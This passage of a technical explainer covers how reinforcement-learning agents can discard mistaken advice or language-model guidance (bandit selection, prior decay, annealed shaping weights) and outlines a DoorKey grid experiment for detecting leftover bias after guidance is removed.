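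A learning agent starts badly and improves, so its early returns can make mistaken advice look like the better option. Satsangi and Behboudian illustrate this on a 20×20 grid where the goal gives a reward of 100, each step has a penalty of 0.1 and an episode ends after 2,000 steps. Friendly but mistaken advice leads the agent to a nearer exit with a reward of 5, for a return of about 3. An untrained agent that wanders until time runs out gets −200, although it could eventually learn to get about 96. A simple bandit, which usually picked the option with the higher average return so far, kept following the advice.

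In their most effective remedy, the agent forecasts how each option's return will grow, assuming that practice never lowers it, and picks the option with the highest optimistic forecast. On the grid, this agent found the best policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice. It also learned faster than the agent without advice when the advice was good, and recovered quickly when the advice pointed directly away from the goal.

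A simpler version follows the advice half the time and the agent's own policy the other half, then discards the advice for good once its average return drops below the policy's. This removed hostile advice from the start. Friendly advice could last much longer, because the policy's average includes all its early failures. If the policy scored −200 in each of its first 100 episodes and 96 in each one after that, it would need about 220 episodes at 96 to overtake advice that averaged 3.

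These methods keep some unadvised episodes, which protects against the trap in success-based weights. But they make strong assumptions. The forecasts treat each option's return as independent of how often the agent picks the other, even though the agent's own policy also learns from advised episodes. Satsangi and Behboudian compared their methods with unadvised agents and simpler bandits, but not with PIES on a well-chosen fixed schedule.

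A system can also learn the weight. Satsangi and Behboudian describe a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues in which the agent trains on the weighted signal while an outer loop adjusts the weighting to increase the true return. They object that such methods don't account for the agent's continuing improvement, so the methods may favour advice that helps early on. These methods would also work poorly for an agent that almost never toggles the door. If every return is 0, a small change in the weight doesn't change the return, so the outer loop has no information about how to adjust it.

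The guidance can also fade separately for each action as evidence accumulates. One way is to treat the language model's guess about an action's value as if it were n₀ earlier observations. After n real observations, the guess has weight n₀/(n₀ + n) in the estimate. Suppose n₀ = 10 and the agent already knows an action worth 0.5. If the model wrongly values a useless action at 1, the estimate drops below 0.5 after 11 attempts. If it wrongly values an excellent action at 0, an agent that always picks the highest estimate never tries that action, so the guess keeps its full weight. A schedule based on time would remove the guess from the estimate, but the agent would still need a reason to try the action.

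### A test for leftover bias

A test of annealing needs a task that an unguided agent can learn, because that agent's performance is the standard for full recovery. The 5×5 DoorKey grid meets this requirement, but plain PPO rarely solves the 8×8 grid.

The test could use four groups of agents, each with the same set of starting networks:

| Group | Guidance at the locked door | Weight ξ |
|---|---|---|
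| Control | None | 0 |
| Helpful | Rewards toggling | 0.25 to 0 over 1,000 updates |
| Opposite | Rewards turning away | 0.25 to 0 over 1,000 updates |
| Opposite, constant | Rewards turning away | 0.25 throughout |

The helpful and opposite groups receive signals of the same size on the same schedule. If annealing removes all the effects of guidance, the two groups should end up alike. Comparing them also cancels side effects that any guidance would have, such as noisier updates.

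The group with constant opposite guidance shows whether the mistake is strong enough to hurt performance. If these agents do as well as the control group, the guidance had little effect, and recovery in the annealed group is weak evidence that annealing works.

After update 1,000, all guidance has to be off in the annealed groups, including action penalties and old shaping rewards in storage. The learning rate should stay constant, and the agents then need to train for a long time on the true reward alone. A needless turn adds about two steps, because the agent has to turn back, and this lowers the reward by roughly 0.034 with a limit of 100 steps. With U = 0.72, the two-action model predicts that the opposite group needs about 2,600 updates to return to an even choice. Evaluations could come at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 updates, always on the true reward and without guidance.

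If the gap between the helpful and opposite groups shrinks towards zero over these evaluations, the mistake only slowed learning. If the gap stays the same while the control group succeeds, the bias has lasted as long as anyone is likely to train. To find out why, the designer could start some episodes beyond the door. Quick recovery would suggest that the agent had lacked experience there, rather than that the problem was in the network, as continued failure would suggest.

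A trap may catch only some agents, so an experiment needs enough runs to detect it. If the trap catches one agent in ten, an experiment with four seeds has a 34% chance of including at least one trapped agent, and an experiment with 30 seeds has a 96% chance. Even if all 30 runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

A small leftover habit can also be hard to detect from return alone. An agent that turns once before opening the door loses only about 0.03 of return, a difference that variation between runs could easily hide. A more sensitive test is to place each trained agent at the locked door with the key and record how likely it is to toggle.
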